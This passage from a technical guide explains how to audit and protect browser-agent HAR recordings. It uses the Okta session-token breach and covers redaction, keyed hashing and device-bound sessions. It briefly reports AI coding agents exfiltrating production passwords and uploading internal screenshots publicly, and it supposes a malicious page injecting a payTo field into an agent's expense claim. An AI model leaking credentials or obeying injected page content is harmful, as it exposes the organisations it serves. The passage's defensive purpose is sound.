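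After this filtering, the proxy had 778,500 requests and WebREC had 776,229, a difference of less than 0.3%. The difference came partly from requests that the browser was still sending when the recording ended, and partly from internal redirects that never left the browser. An auditor should therefore expect a few mismatches even in an unaltered log. One analytics ping missing at the end of a session is weak evidence of tampering, but an order request missing from the middle needs an explanation.

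The supplier's server log would be the best check on the order itself. It could contain the order number, quantity, time, IP address and account. The auditor should match the order number first, because the two clocks may differ and the supplier may have received other orders in the same second. Someone who searches a server log for the wrong kind of event can also miss the relevant entries, as Okta's investigators did in 2023.

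Most operators can't demand another company's server logs, but they can usually get the order history, the confirmation email and the invoice. If these list 120 cartridges and the network log lists 12, someone may have edited the log, or the supplier may have changed the quantity after receiving the request. If the log's hash chain is intact and an outside organisation received the final hash at 14:01, an edit after that is very unlikely. The auditor would then have to consider whether the recorder saved the wrong quantity at 14:00, and ask the supplier for a copy of the request it received.

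## The 2023 Okta breach: session tokens in uploaded HAR files

A hash chain can reveal changes to a log, but it can't stop anyone from reading it. In autumn 2023, attackers read files in the support system of Okta, a login company. They used session tokens from some of the HAR files there to take over the Okta sessions of five of the company's more than 18,000 customers.

### From a saved password to the customers' files

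When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff often ask for a HAR file to replicate what the browser did, according to *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* by David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer. The customer uploads the file to a support case. Many of the people who upload these files are administrators, whose accounts can change how everyone else in their company logs in.

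The attackers entered the support system through a service account, a type of account normally used by software rather than a person. It could view and update support cases. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reported that an Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and that the service account's username and password had been saved to that profile's Google account. Most likely, someone then broke into the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

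Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, normally makes a stolen password much less useful. But the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023) explained that service accounts usually can't use MFA in the same way, because they log in without a person present. It quoted the journalist Dan Goodin, who argued that Okta should at least have restricted the IP addresses from which the account could log in.

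The dates below come from Bradbury's timeline and the customers' own reports.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | The attackers' access to the support system begins |
| 29 September | They use the session of an administrator at 1Password, which makes a password manager; 1Password alerts Okta |
| 2 October | They use the session of an administrator at BeyondTrust, a security company, which also alerts Okta |
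| 12 October | A third customer reports suspicious activity |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust gives Okta an IP address that the attackers used |
| 16 October | Okta uses the address to find the service account's activity |
| 17 October | Okta disables the account and revokes the session tokens in the files it knows about |
| 18 October | The attackers use a token against Cloudflare; Okta discovers that its logs lack the last hours of the attackers' access |
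| 19 October | Okta finds more downloaded files, revokes their tokens and alerts all its customers |

The attackers accessed files belonging to 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some of these were HAR files containing session tokens, which the attackers used to hijack sessions at five customers. That figure counts customers rather than individual logins, and *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira et al., 2023) reported two compromised employee accounts at Cloudflare alone.

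### Why the stolen tokens worked despite MFA

BeyondTrust's administrator logged in with FIDO2, a standard in which a device such as a security key proves that it holds a secret without revealing it. The HAR file contained the session cookie that Okta issued after that login. Anyone who sent the cookie could continue the session, even though nothing in the file would have let them repeat the login.

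1Password tested this explanation. Its internal *Security Incident report* (2023) describes how staff made another HAR file, loaded its cookies into a browser and reproduced the attackers' actions.

A server can still ask for more than the cookie, as the attack on BeyondTrust shows. According to BeyondTrust (2023), the attackers first used the cookie within 30 minutes of the upload. Three parts of Okta treated it differently:

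- The administrator console refused access, because BeyondTrust allowed only company-managed devices running Okta's own verification app.
- The main dashboard counted the visit as a new sign-in and asked for MFA.
- The API accepted the cookie, and the attackers used it to create an account called `svc_network_backup`, which looked like one of BeyondTrust's existing service accounts.

BeyondTrust disabled the new account before the attackers could use it. If the attackers had set it up unnoticed, revoking the stolen token wouldn't have ended their access.

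The attackers had tried something similar at 1Password, where they used the stolen session to change and activate a connection that let people log in to Okta through Google. They came back on 2 October to use it, but 1Password had already removed it. 1Password (2023) concluded that the attackers had accessed no user data, and BeyondTrust and Cloudflare reported no effect on their customers.

### How investigators missed the downloads for 14 days

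Okta's support system recorded the attackers' downloads, but investigators looked for the wrong type of event. When someone opened a file from the separate Files tab, the system logged a different event type, with a different record ID, than when they opened it from within a support case. The attackers used the Files tab, while Okta's investigators began with access to the cases and then checked the logs linked to them.

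A simplified, invented log shows the problem:

| Event | Record | Account | IP address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case attachment viewed | Case 1042 | Support engineer | Okta's office |
| File downloaded | File 88213 | Service account | Unfamiliar |

Both rows concern the same HAR file, but searching for case 1042 finds only the first. Searching for the unfamiliar IP address finds the second regardless of its event type, which is why BeyondTrust's information was so useful.

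The logs Okta provided showed that the support engineer hadn't opened the HAR file until after the attack. This result was incomplete, but 1Password had reason to trust it. Its security staff downloaded the file from the case themselves to check that the logs would have recorded an earlier download, and the event appeared. However, this tested only one of the two routes to the file.

With the support system apparently ruled out, 1Password's staff thought malware on the employee's laptop was the most likely cause, although a scan found none and the employee's other accounts showed nothing unusual. They also considered the hotel Wi-Fi that the employee had used for the upload, but concluded that encryption had protected the file. Okta's investigators also suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Okta's deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company had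 initially believed that BeyondTrust's alert didn't result from a breach at Okta either.

BeyondTrust had better grounds for suspecting Okta. FIDO2 made a phishing attack on the login unlikely, and an examination of the administrator's systems found no sign of compromise but did find the HAR file, which stood out because administrators made such files only in exceptional circumstances.

The second gap in Okta's logs may have allowed the attack on Cloudflare. On 17 October Okta revoked the tokens in every file it knew the attackers had accessed, but log entries for the attackers' final hours of access arrived late. The attackers used a token from a Cloudflare support ticket on 18 October, a day before Okta revoked the tokens in the remaining files. The dates suggest that Cloudflare's file was among those missing from the first search, though neither company's account confirms this. Cloudflare's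 staff detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified them.

### The separate list of support users

In November 2023, Okta announced that the attackers had also downloaded a report listing everyone who used its support system. The report was separate from the 134 customers' files and contained no passwords or session tokens. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023), the only contact information for 99.6% of the people listed was a name and email address. KrebsOnSecurity gave the figure as nearly 97% at the time.

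The report covered users at almost all of Okta's customers, except those in certain US government environments and those using a separate support system for its Auth0 product. The main risk was phishing, because the attackers had a list that included many Okta administrators.

The attackers ran the report on 28 September, at the start of the breach. Okta's investigators knew about the download but misjudged its contents because they recreated the report with filters that the attackers had removed. When they reviewed their work in November, they noticed that the attackers' file was larger than their own copy. A version without filters was much closer to the size in the log.

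Okta later hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg, which found no evidence of further malicious activity, according to Okta.

### What the remedies would have prevented

| Remedy | What it would probably have prevented | What it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops | The employee saving the service account's password to a personal Google account | Someone stealing the password in another way |
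| More monitoring of the support system | Part of the 14-day delay | The first downloads |
| Disabling the service account | Further downloads through that account | Use of tokens the attackers had already copied |
| Revoking the session tokens | Further use of those tokens | Use of accounts or login connections the attackers had created |
| Binding administrators' sessions to their network | Use of an administrator's token from most other networks | Use from the same network, or theft of other data in the file |

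The last remedy requires administrators to log in again if their session moves to an IP address with a different autonomous system number, which identifies a network run by one organisation, such as an internet provider. It would probably have stopped the attack on BeyondTrust, where the attackers used the stolen cookie from an address in Malaysia. It could also have stopped the attack on 1Password, whose employee uploaded the file from a hotel while the attackers used a rented server in the US. In both cases, the attackers would have needed the administrator's login credentials to continue. But when Okta first released the feature, customers had to turn it on themselves.

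Okta also began ending administrator console sessions by default after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes of inactivity. The 12-hour limit would have been far too long to stop the attack on BeyondTrust. The 15-minute limit might have helped if the administrator had stopped working immediately after the upload, but not if the session had stayed active.

Another new feature requires administrators to repeat MFA before making certain high-impact changes in the console. That might have prevented the change to 1Password's Google connection. It would have been less likely to help BeyondTrust, because the attackers created their account through the API.

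Removing the tokens before upload would have prevented all five hijackings despite Okta's other failures. Okta already recommended this, but customers had to do it themselves. Okta's support site now tries to redact HAR files automatically before they leave the customer's computer, according to Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces*. Cloudflare released its own tool, described in *Introducing HAR Sanitizer*, and Chrome later changed its export to remove some credentials by default.

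Revocation also has to include every stolen credential, not just session tokens. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas described how Cloudflare failed to replace one access token and three service account credentials that had leaked in the Okta breach, because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. In November the attackers used them to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code. Prince and colleagues don't specify whether these credentials came from a HAR file. After the attack, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials and deleted every HAR file on its wiki, in case any contained tokens.

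### Applying the case to agent recordings

Employees at 1Password and BeyondTrust each made a HAR file by hand because support staff had asked for one. An operator that audits browser agents may instead record every session automatically and store all the files in one place. Each file can contain logins for several services.

Suppose an operator runs 200 agent sessions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. In each one, the agent logs in afresh to three services, and the operator keeps the HAR files for 30 days:

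- Files in storage: 200 × 30 = 6,000
- Session tokens in those files: 6,000 × 3 = 18,000
- Tokens that still work, if logins last 12 hours: 200 × 3 × 0.5 = 300
- Tokens that still work, if logins last 14 days: 200 × 3 × 14 = 8,400

Someone who copied the whole store could therefore have hundreds or thousands of working logins. If the agents instead reuse one browser profile, the store may contain fewer different tokens, but each could appear in many files. The operator can reduce the number of working logins by having agents log out after each task, as long as the service ends the session on its server and doesn't just delete the browser's cookie.

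A stolen agent session may also be harder to notice. A 1Password employee received an email about a report listing administrators and knew they hadn't requested it. An agent's account might send such emails to an inbox nobody reads, or a person might see one and assume the agent had requested the report. A session that appeared in a new location without a login helped alert BeyondTrust, but a new location could be normal for an agent in a hosted browser.

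Binding a session to a network is also weaker protection for these agents. If the hosted browser runs at a large cloud provider, an attacker could rent a server from the same provider and might get the same autonomous system number. Okta later added a stricter option that ends a session when its IP address changes, but this could log the agent out whenever the hosted browser moved to another server.

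The Okta case suggests two precautions for the store. The recorder's service account needs permission to add files but not to read existing ones, so its password would be of little use to someone looking for tokens. The operator should also keep a list of the accounts in each recording, to know whose tokens to revoke after a theft. Okta had to copy and examine the stolen files before it could revoke their tokens, which would take much longer with 6,000 recordings.

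The operator should test the store's access log by downloading a file by every available route, such as the web page, the API and a backup, and checking that one search finds every download. A test like 1Password's, using only the most obvious route, could give false confidence.

The recordings can also help an investigator after a session token is stolen. If a service's log contains a request to create an account and the agent's network log doesn't, someone else may have used the session, or the recorder may have missed a request from a service worker or another tab.

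### Exposures of agent records in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing session tokens from a browser agent's HAR files or CDP logs. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim might notice a hijacked account without tracing the token to a recording, as nearly happened at 1Password. The closest documented cases involve other kinds of agent records.

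Secrets are common in the logs of coding agents. *Soei* (2026), a study of ways to record what software agents do, examined 45 sessions from five months of one developer's work. Sixteen of them contained a total of 1,326 records with text that looked like a credential. The most reliable matches were 208 copies of five tokens. Agents had repeated secrets in their messages and included them in commands. Deleting every copy would be laborious, but revoking the five tokens would make all the copies useless.

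Developers sometimes publish such logs. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered 62 API keys and 33 passwords from real users' sessions in public repositories.

A log can expose secrets to another company even if nobody publishes it. In a case reported in TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, a coding assistant needed one access token from a configuration file that also contained production passwords. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, it read the entire file and sent the contents to an external AI service.

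Central stores are an attractive target because they combine records from many agents. Miggo Security found a flaw in LangSmith, a service that stores and monitors records of AI systems and processes nearly a billion events a day. An attacker could have taken over a user's account if the user was logged in and opened a malicious link. LangSmith's developer, LangChain, fixed the hosted version within two weeks of learning of the flaw. Miggo Security did not report a known theft. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that an unprotected database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left millions of credentials accessible. These were stored credentials rather than recordings of sessions.

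The largest known exposure of agents' visual records is PixelLeak, which the security company Glow disclosed in September 2026. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images came from developers at more than 300 organisations and included customer billing records. The agents had taken screenshots to prove that their changes worked, but couldn't attach them to private code reviews from the command line, so some put them in public repositories. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that the material also included screen recordings of software for moving money.

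In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where the company's security team was less likely to find them. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week.

A HAR file could contain both a customer's bill and the session cookie, while a screenshot from the same session normally wouldn't include the cookie. If a manager asked an agent to prove that it had filed a restaurant expense, the agent might share its HAR file if it had access to it, as Okta customers did with Okta's support team. The operator can prevent this by storing the HAR file where the agent can't read it and giving the manager only the expense number and the server's response.

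## Chrome's sanitised export and what redaction leaves

Since Chrome 130, released in October 2024, DevTools has removed some credentials from HAR files by default. The code change, Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default*, renamed the usual menu options "Export HAR (sanitized)" and "Copy all as HAR (sanitized)". To get the full file, a user has to turn on the setting "Allow to generate HAR (with sensitive data)", which adds a second pair of options. Posit, a data science software company, says on its support page *What is a HAR file?* that all Chromium-based browsers sanitise their exports from version 130 onwards, so the change also affects Edge.

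The filter takes up only a few lines of Chromium's export code. In each entry, it:

- empties the `cookies` lists of the request and the response
- deletes the request headers `Cookie` and `Authorization`
- deletes the response header `Set-Cookie`

The header's name has to match exactly, except for capitalisation. One of Chromium's tests builds a request with the headers `Authorization`, `Cookie` and `Origin`, and checks that only `Origin` remains.

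The exporter doesn't mark the file as sanitised, so sanitisation is one more possible reason for a missing `Cookie` header, which is ambiguous even in a full export. If a long session on a site that requires a login has no cookies at all, the file probably came from a sanitised export. On an HTTP/1.1 connection, the response's `headersSize` is another clue, because the exporter measures the original header text and doesn't adjust the figure when it removes headers. For example, if `headersSize` is 412 but the status line and remaining headers total 330 characters, the missing 82 characters are about the length of a `Set-Cookie` header.

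Some people who exported HAR files from early releases of Chrome 130 got empty ones. According to a thread in Google's *Chrome DevTools* discussion group, this was a bug that version 130.0.6723.69 fixed. Zendesk, which makes customer support software, has a help page that instead links the empty files to the new default and recommends turning on the sensitive-data setting. Anyone who followed that advice may still have the setting on, which makes it easier to share sensitive data by mistake.

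### Seven secrets in one session

Suppose an agent has to change a hotel booking, but the company has lost the password for its account on the travel site. The agent opens a reset link from an email, sets a new password, logs in and asks about the booking in the site's live chat. The session contains seven secrets (all invented):

| Secret | Where it appears | In the sanitised export? |
|---|---|---|
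| Session cookie | `Cookie: session=8c1f` | No |
| Bearer token | `Authorization: Bearer tok-a91` | No |
| API key | `X-Api-Key: key-77d` | Yes |
| Reset token | `https://travel.example/reset?token=rst-40b` | Yes |
| New password | Request body: `{"password":"Lyon&Tram58"}` | Yes |
| Access token | Response body: `{"access_token":"tok-e35"}` | Almost certainly, if DevTools could get the body |
| Chat token | WebSocket message: `{"auth":"cht-c02"}` | Yes |

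The export therefore removes two of the seven. The response body is the least certain case, because DevTools adds response text after it filters the entries. An older version of Chromium's HAR writer writes that text to the file unredacted. The change that introduced sanitising mentions only cookies and authorization information, so nothing in it suggests that DevTools now filters bodies. The exporter also adds WebSocket messages after filtering.

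The bearer token and the access token are often the same. When they are, the export would remove every copy from the request headers but leave the one in the response, so anyone with the file could still use the token.

Other secrets also appear in several places. The reset token is in the request's `url` and `queryString` fields and the page's `title` field. It may also be in the `Referer` header of later requests to the same site. If the password had been sent through an ordinary HTML form, it could appear in both the request body text and the separate list of form fields. Someone who redacts a file by hand should therefore search for the value, not just delete the field where they first saw it.

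Okta similarly advises customers who typed a password while recording to download the sanitised file, open it in a text editor and search for the password. An operator can test any redaction tool by running a session with seven made-up secrets and searching the result for each one. The search has to allow for different encodings. In an ordinary form, the password `Lyon&Tram58` becomes `Lyon%26Tram58`, and in a binary WebSocket message it would be inside a base64 string.

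### Recorders that read CDP directly

Chrome sanitises HAR files by default only when they are exported from DevTools. A program such as *chrome har* bypasses that export, so whoever sets up the recorder has to arrange the redaction. In the comparison of recorders, the defaults often included no redaction or didn't specify any.

A custom recorder can redact more than Chrome's filter does, because the operator knows some of the secrets in advance. If the operator gave the agent a password, the recorder can replace that exact string wherever it appears. It can also take a token such as `tok-a91` from an `Authorization` header and search the response bodies, URLs and WebSocket messages for the same value. This search works best after the session, because the response that issued the token came before the first request that used it. Until then, the unredacted data has to stay where the agent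 and other users can't read it.

### What different redaction methods cost an auditor

| Method | Effect on the travel session | Cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove listed fields | Removes the API key only if `X-Api-Key` is on the list | Low, unless a harmless field has a listed name |
| Keep only listed fields | Can remove all seven secrets | High if the unexpected field was the important one |
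| Match patterns | Can find tokens in any field but will probably miss the password | Some harmless values disappear |
| Remove only a token's signature | Works only for signed tokens | Low, because the rest of the token remains readable |
| Replace values with keyed hashes | Can hide any secret that another method has found | The auditor can compare values but not read them |

Lists of fields to remove can be much longer than Chrome's. *redact.rs*, a source file from a HAR tool, lists seven headers, including `X-Api-Key` and `Proxy-Authorization`, and 11 query parameter names, including `token`. It also identifies `Referer` and `Location` as headers that contain URLs, which might hold a second copy of a reset token. This list covers the API key and the reset token in the example, but it would miss the key if the travel site called its header `X-Travel-Key`. Okta's upload tool has the same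 limitation, and its documentation warns about password fields with uncommon names. A broad list can also delete evidence. *redact.rs* also lists `key`, but on some sites that parameter might only identify a booking.

Redacted files are easier to audit if the tool leaves a label where each secret was. SendSafely, a file-transfer company, describes a tool based on Cloudflare's code that replaces each value with a label for the type of secret. An auditor can then tell whether an `Authorization` header was redacted or was never there.

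A list of fields to keep is safer when a site changes. The Home Office's *Securing application logging* (2023) recommends that developers log selected fields instead of whole objects, because an object that is safe to log today may gain a sensitive field later. For the restaurant expense, an operator might keep the method, address, status, amount, date and note. But if a malicious page tricked the agent into adding a `payTo` field with someone else's bank account, the redacted log would still show a normal expense claim. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the names of all fields and removing only the values of unlisted ones, so that the auditor would at least see that `payTo` existed.

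Abrega's *har-cleaner*, a library for removing sensitive data from HAR files, accepts either a list of headers to remove or a list of headers to keep, but both use the same setting, `scrubSpecificHeader`. The listed headers are removed when `scrubAllRequestHeaders` is off and kept when it is on. An operator who listed `Authorization` and then turned on `scrubAllRequestHeaders` as an extra precaution would delete every request header except `Authorization`.

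Pattern matching looks for the form of a secret rather than its field name. It works well for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common kind of signed token, because they have three parts separated by dots and normally begin with `eyJ`, the base64 form of the opening characters of a JSON object. A program can find one in a URL, a response body or a text WebSocket message. Other patterns depend more on the surrounding text. A search for "Bearer" followed by a long string would find a token in an `Authorization` header but not in `{"access_token":"…"}`. No general pattern can identify `Lyon&Tram58` as a password, and a pattern loose enough to catch every random-looking string would also remove file hashes and some order numbers.

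### Cloudflare's sanitiser and signed tokens

Cloudflare's HAR sanitiser runs in the user's own browser, so Cloudflare doesn't receive the original file. By default it removes all session cookies and tokens that it recognises. For tokens from Cloudflare Access, the company's login service, it can instead remove only the signature. This invented JWT shows the difference:

```text
Before: eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiJ9.eyJzdWIiOiJhZ2VudC03In0.k3VwQ9xT
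After:  eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiJ9.eyJzdWIiOiJhZ2VudC03In0.
```

The middle part decodes to `{"sub":"agent-7"}`, so an auditor can still see which account the agent used, even though a server that checks signatures will reject the shortened token. A real token normally also has an expiry time, which could explain why the server suddenly refused the agent's requests.

The auditor can't verify the account name cryptographically without the signature, since anyone could have changed the middle part of the token. The remaining text may also be personal data. Okta's tool also removes the signatures from security tokens but deliberately leaves the user information, and Okta recommends recording with a test account. Removing the signature doesn't work for a token like `tok-a91`, which is an unsigned string that the server looks up.

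Cloudflare's *Detect and sanitize HAR files* (2026) announces a filter that helps companies stop unsanitised files from leaving their networks. The filter can block HAR uploads or redirect the user to Cloudflare's sanitiser. The sanitiser adds a tamper-evident marker, and the filter flags the file again if anyone edits it later. According to the announcement, the blocking option stops any HAR file that hasn't been through Cloudflare's sanitiser. It should therefore also block sanitised exports from Chrome, which is reasonable given the five secrets left in the travel example.

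### Keyed hashes

An auditor often needs to know whether two requests used the same login, but not the session token itself. A keyed hash provides this. The recorder combines each secret with a private key and replaces the secret with the resulting hash. The same token always produces the same hash under the same key. With invented and shortened hashes, part of an expense session might look like this:

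| Time | Request | Hash of the session cookie |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Submit the expense | `4be1` |
| 10:01 | Upload the invoice | `4be1` |
| 10:09 | Change the bank details | `c70a` |

The request that changed the bank details carried a different session token. The site might have renewed the agent's session, or another person might have logged in using the same browser. If the recorder also hashed the values in `Set-Cookie` headers, the auditor could look for the response that issued the token with the hash `c70a`. A sanitised export from Chrome would contain none of this evidence.

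The recorder should hash each cookie separately. If it hashed the whole `Cookie` header, a new analytics cookie would change the hash even though the login was the same. It should also leave out the word "Bearer" when it hashes an `Authorization` header, so that the hash matches the hash of the token in the response that issued it.

Hashes of short secrets are easy to reverse if they are made without a key. A six-digit login code has only a million possible values, so anyone with an ordinary computer could hash them all and find the match. A long random session token is impractical to guess this way. The key therefore matters most for passwords and codes, and the operator should store it separately from the logs.

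HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets for companies, uses this method in its audit log. According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, Vault hashes most text values with HMAC-SHA256, a standard keyed hash, but leaves numbers readable. A recorder that copied this rule would expose a PIN if a site sent it as a JSON number. HashiCorp's */sys/audit-hash* describes a command that calculates the hash of a known value. If investigators learn that someone has stolen a token, they can search the log for its hash to find every request that used it.

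*Sanitize HAR files* (Romaniello, 2023) offers a similar option for cookies and tokens, but the program adds a new random value each time it runs, so an auditor can compare requests within one file but not across two sessions sanitised separately. The program always masks passwords completely, which is sensible because people choose guessable passwords.

Shortening the hashes can make different tokens look identical. Okta's upload tool replaces most cookies with the first characters of a hash. If a tool kept only four hexadecimal characters, there would be 65,536 possible values, and a log with 100 different tokens would have about a 7% chance that at least two shared a value. Keeping 16 characters would make such a match extremely unlikely.

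*CRV2 LoggingCode*, guidance from the web security nonprofit OWASP, recommends replacing session identifiers with hashes if a log has to track individual sessions. OWASP's newer standard, *V16*, allows session tokens in logs only if the application has hashed or at least partly masked them. Both concern logs that an application writes about itself, but the reasoning also applies to a browser log.

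### Protecting the secrets that remain

Redaction will miss some secrets, so the operator also has to protect the file. Dark Reading's *Harmor Cleans, Sanitizes, Encrypts HAR Files* describes a tool that redacts a HAR file according to a template and then encrypts it. For agent recordings, the recorder can encrypt each file with a public key while the auditor keeps the matching private key on another computer. An attacker who took over the recorder could then read new sessions but not the files already encrypted. Encryption doesn't help if the attacker gets into the auditor's account, so few people should have access to the private key.

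Short retention limits how much an attacker can take. At 200 sessions a day, keeping the original files for seven days instead of 30 cuts the store from 6,000 files to 1,400. If logins last 12 hours, the number of working session tokens stays the same, because the older ones have already expired. The shorter period still removes older copies of passwords, API keys and customer data. The operator also has to delete copies elsewhere. The Home Office notes that logs often move from the system that created them to other stores with different retention and access rules.

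Revoking credentials after each run makes stolen copies useless, but the work involved depends on the secret. University of Alaska's *Generate a HAR file for Troubleshooting* tells users to change their password and end their active sessions if an unredacted file captured a login. In the travel example, the reset token probably expired when it was used, and logging out may end the session. The access token may still work after logout, because some servers accept a signed token until it expires without checking whether the user has logged out. Replacing the API key could interrupt every other agent that uses it, so it's better to give each agent its own key where the service allows this.

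### Device-bound sessions

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a copied session cookie useful for a much shorter time. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, explains the process:

1. When a user logs in, the site's response includes a `Secure-Session-Registration` header.
2. Chrome creates a pair of keys. On Windows, the private key stays in the computer's security chip, and Chrome sends the public key to the site.
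3. The site gives Chrome a short-lived cookie.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, Chrome contacts the site again. The site can ask it to prove that it still has the private key before issuing a new cookie.

A HAR file could contain the cookie but not the private key. Suppose the cookie lasts 10 minutes. If the operator records 200 sessions a day with three logins in each, the number of cookies in the store that still work at any moment would be about:

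200 × 3 × 10 ÷ 1,440 = 4

With ordinary 12-hour logins, it would be 300. An attacker would have to steal and use a file within minutes, whereas Okta's attackers could take half an hour to use one customer's cookie.

The protection depends on how the site sets up its cookies. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that if renewal fails, for example because the security chip is busy, Chrome can fall back to a long-lived cookie if the site still provides one. If the site accepts that cookie alone, a copy from a HAR file could work for as long as an ordinary session token. DBSC also doesn't protect the other six secrets in the travel session or stop malware on the computer running the browser. According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, the aim is to force such malware to act on that computer, where it is easier to detect.

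Browser support is still limited. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* cites Chrome's release notes for a gradual rollout from version 145 on Windows and version 147 on macOS. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, April 2026) gives version 146 as the start of public availability on Windows. Support for devices without secure hardware was still under study at that time, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026). These limits matter for agents because many hosted browsers run on Linux servers.

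Websites have to add support too. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for Google Workspace users with Chrome on Windows. The security monitoring service Report URI has offered it at every login since 1 September. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) called this one of the first production deployments outside Google. An operator can't yet assume that the sites its agents use will support DBSC.

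### When an investigator needs the removed values

Support staff sometimes can't solve a problem from a sanitised file. Posit tells customers that its engineers need the `Cookie`, `Set-Cookie` and `Authorization` headers in most cases, and explains how to restore them. Adobe's *How to generate a HAR file* says that troubleshooting sometimes requires the removed headers. Cradlepoint's *Enabling Sensitive Data in HAR Files for SAML Troubleshooting* says that diagnosing single sign-on faults can require a cookie containing the JWT that the company uses to verify a customer's migration. These are good reasons to keep an option for full capture, but they lead vendors to tell customers to turn off Chrome's protection just before they send the file to someone else.

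An investigator of an agent's session may need the original values for similar reasons, and a sanitised file doesn't contain them. If the agent couldn't log in to the travel site, a keyed hash could show that it submitted the wrong password, but not that it had added a space at the end. If a token is stolen, the service may need the token itself to find and end the right session, especially if the investigator can't identify the account.

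For a reproducible fault, the safest solution is to make a new recording with a test account and a temporary password, which the operator can revoke afterwards. This won't help with a one-off incident, because a repeat of the hotel booking would have different tokens and might not go wrong. Operators who need to investigate such incidents should briefly keep an encrypted original and use a redacted copy for routine audits. They should require a second person's approval to open the original and log each time someone opens it.

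Chrome filters the data when it exports the file, so a user who recorded the session manually and still has it in the Network panel should be able to turn on the sensitive-data setting and export it again in full. Once the user has closed DevTools or cleared the panel, the setting can't restore what the first export left out.
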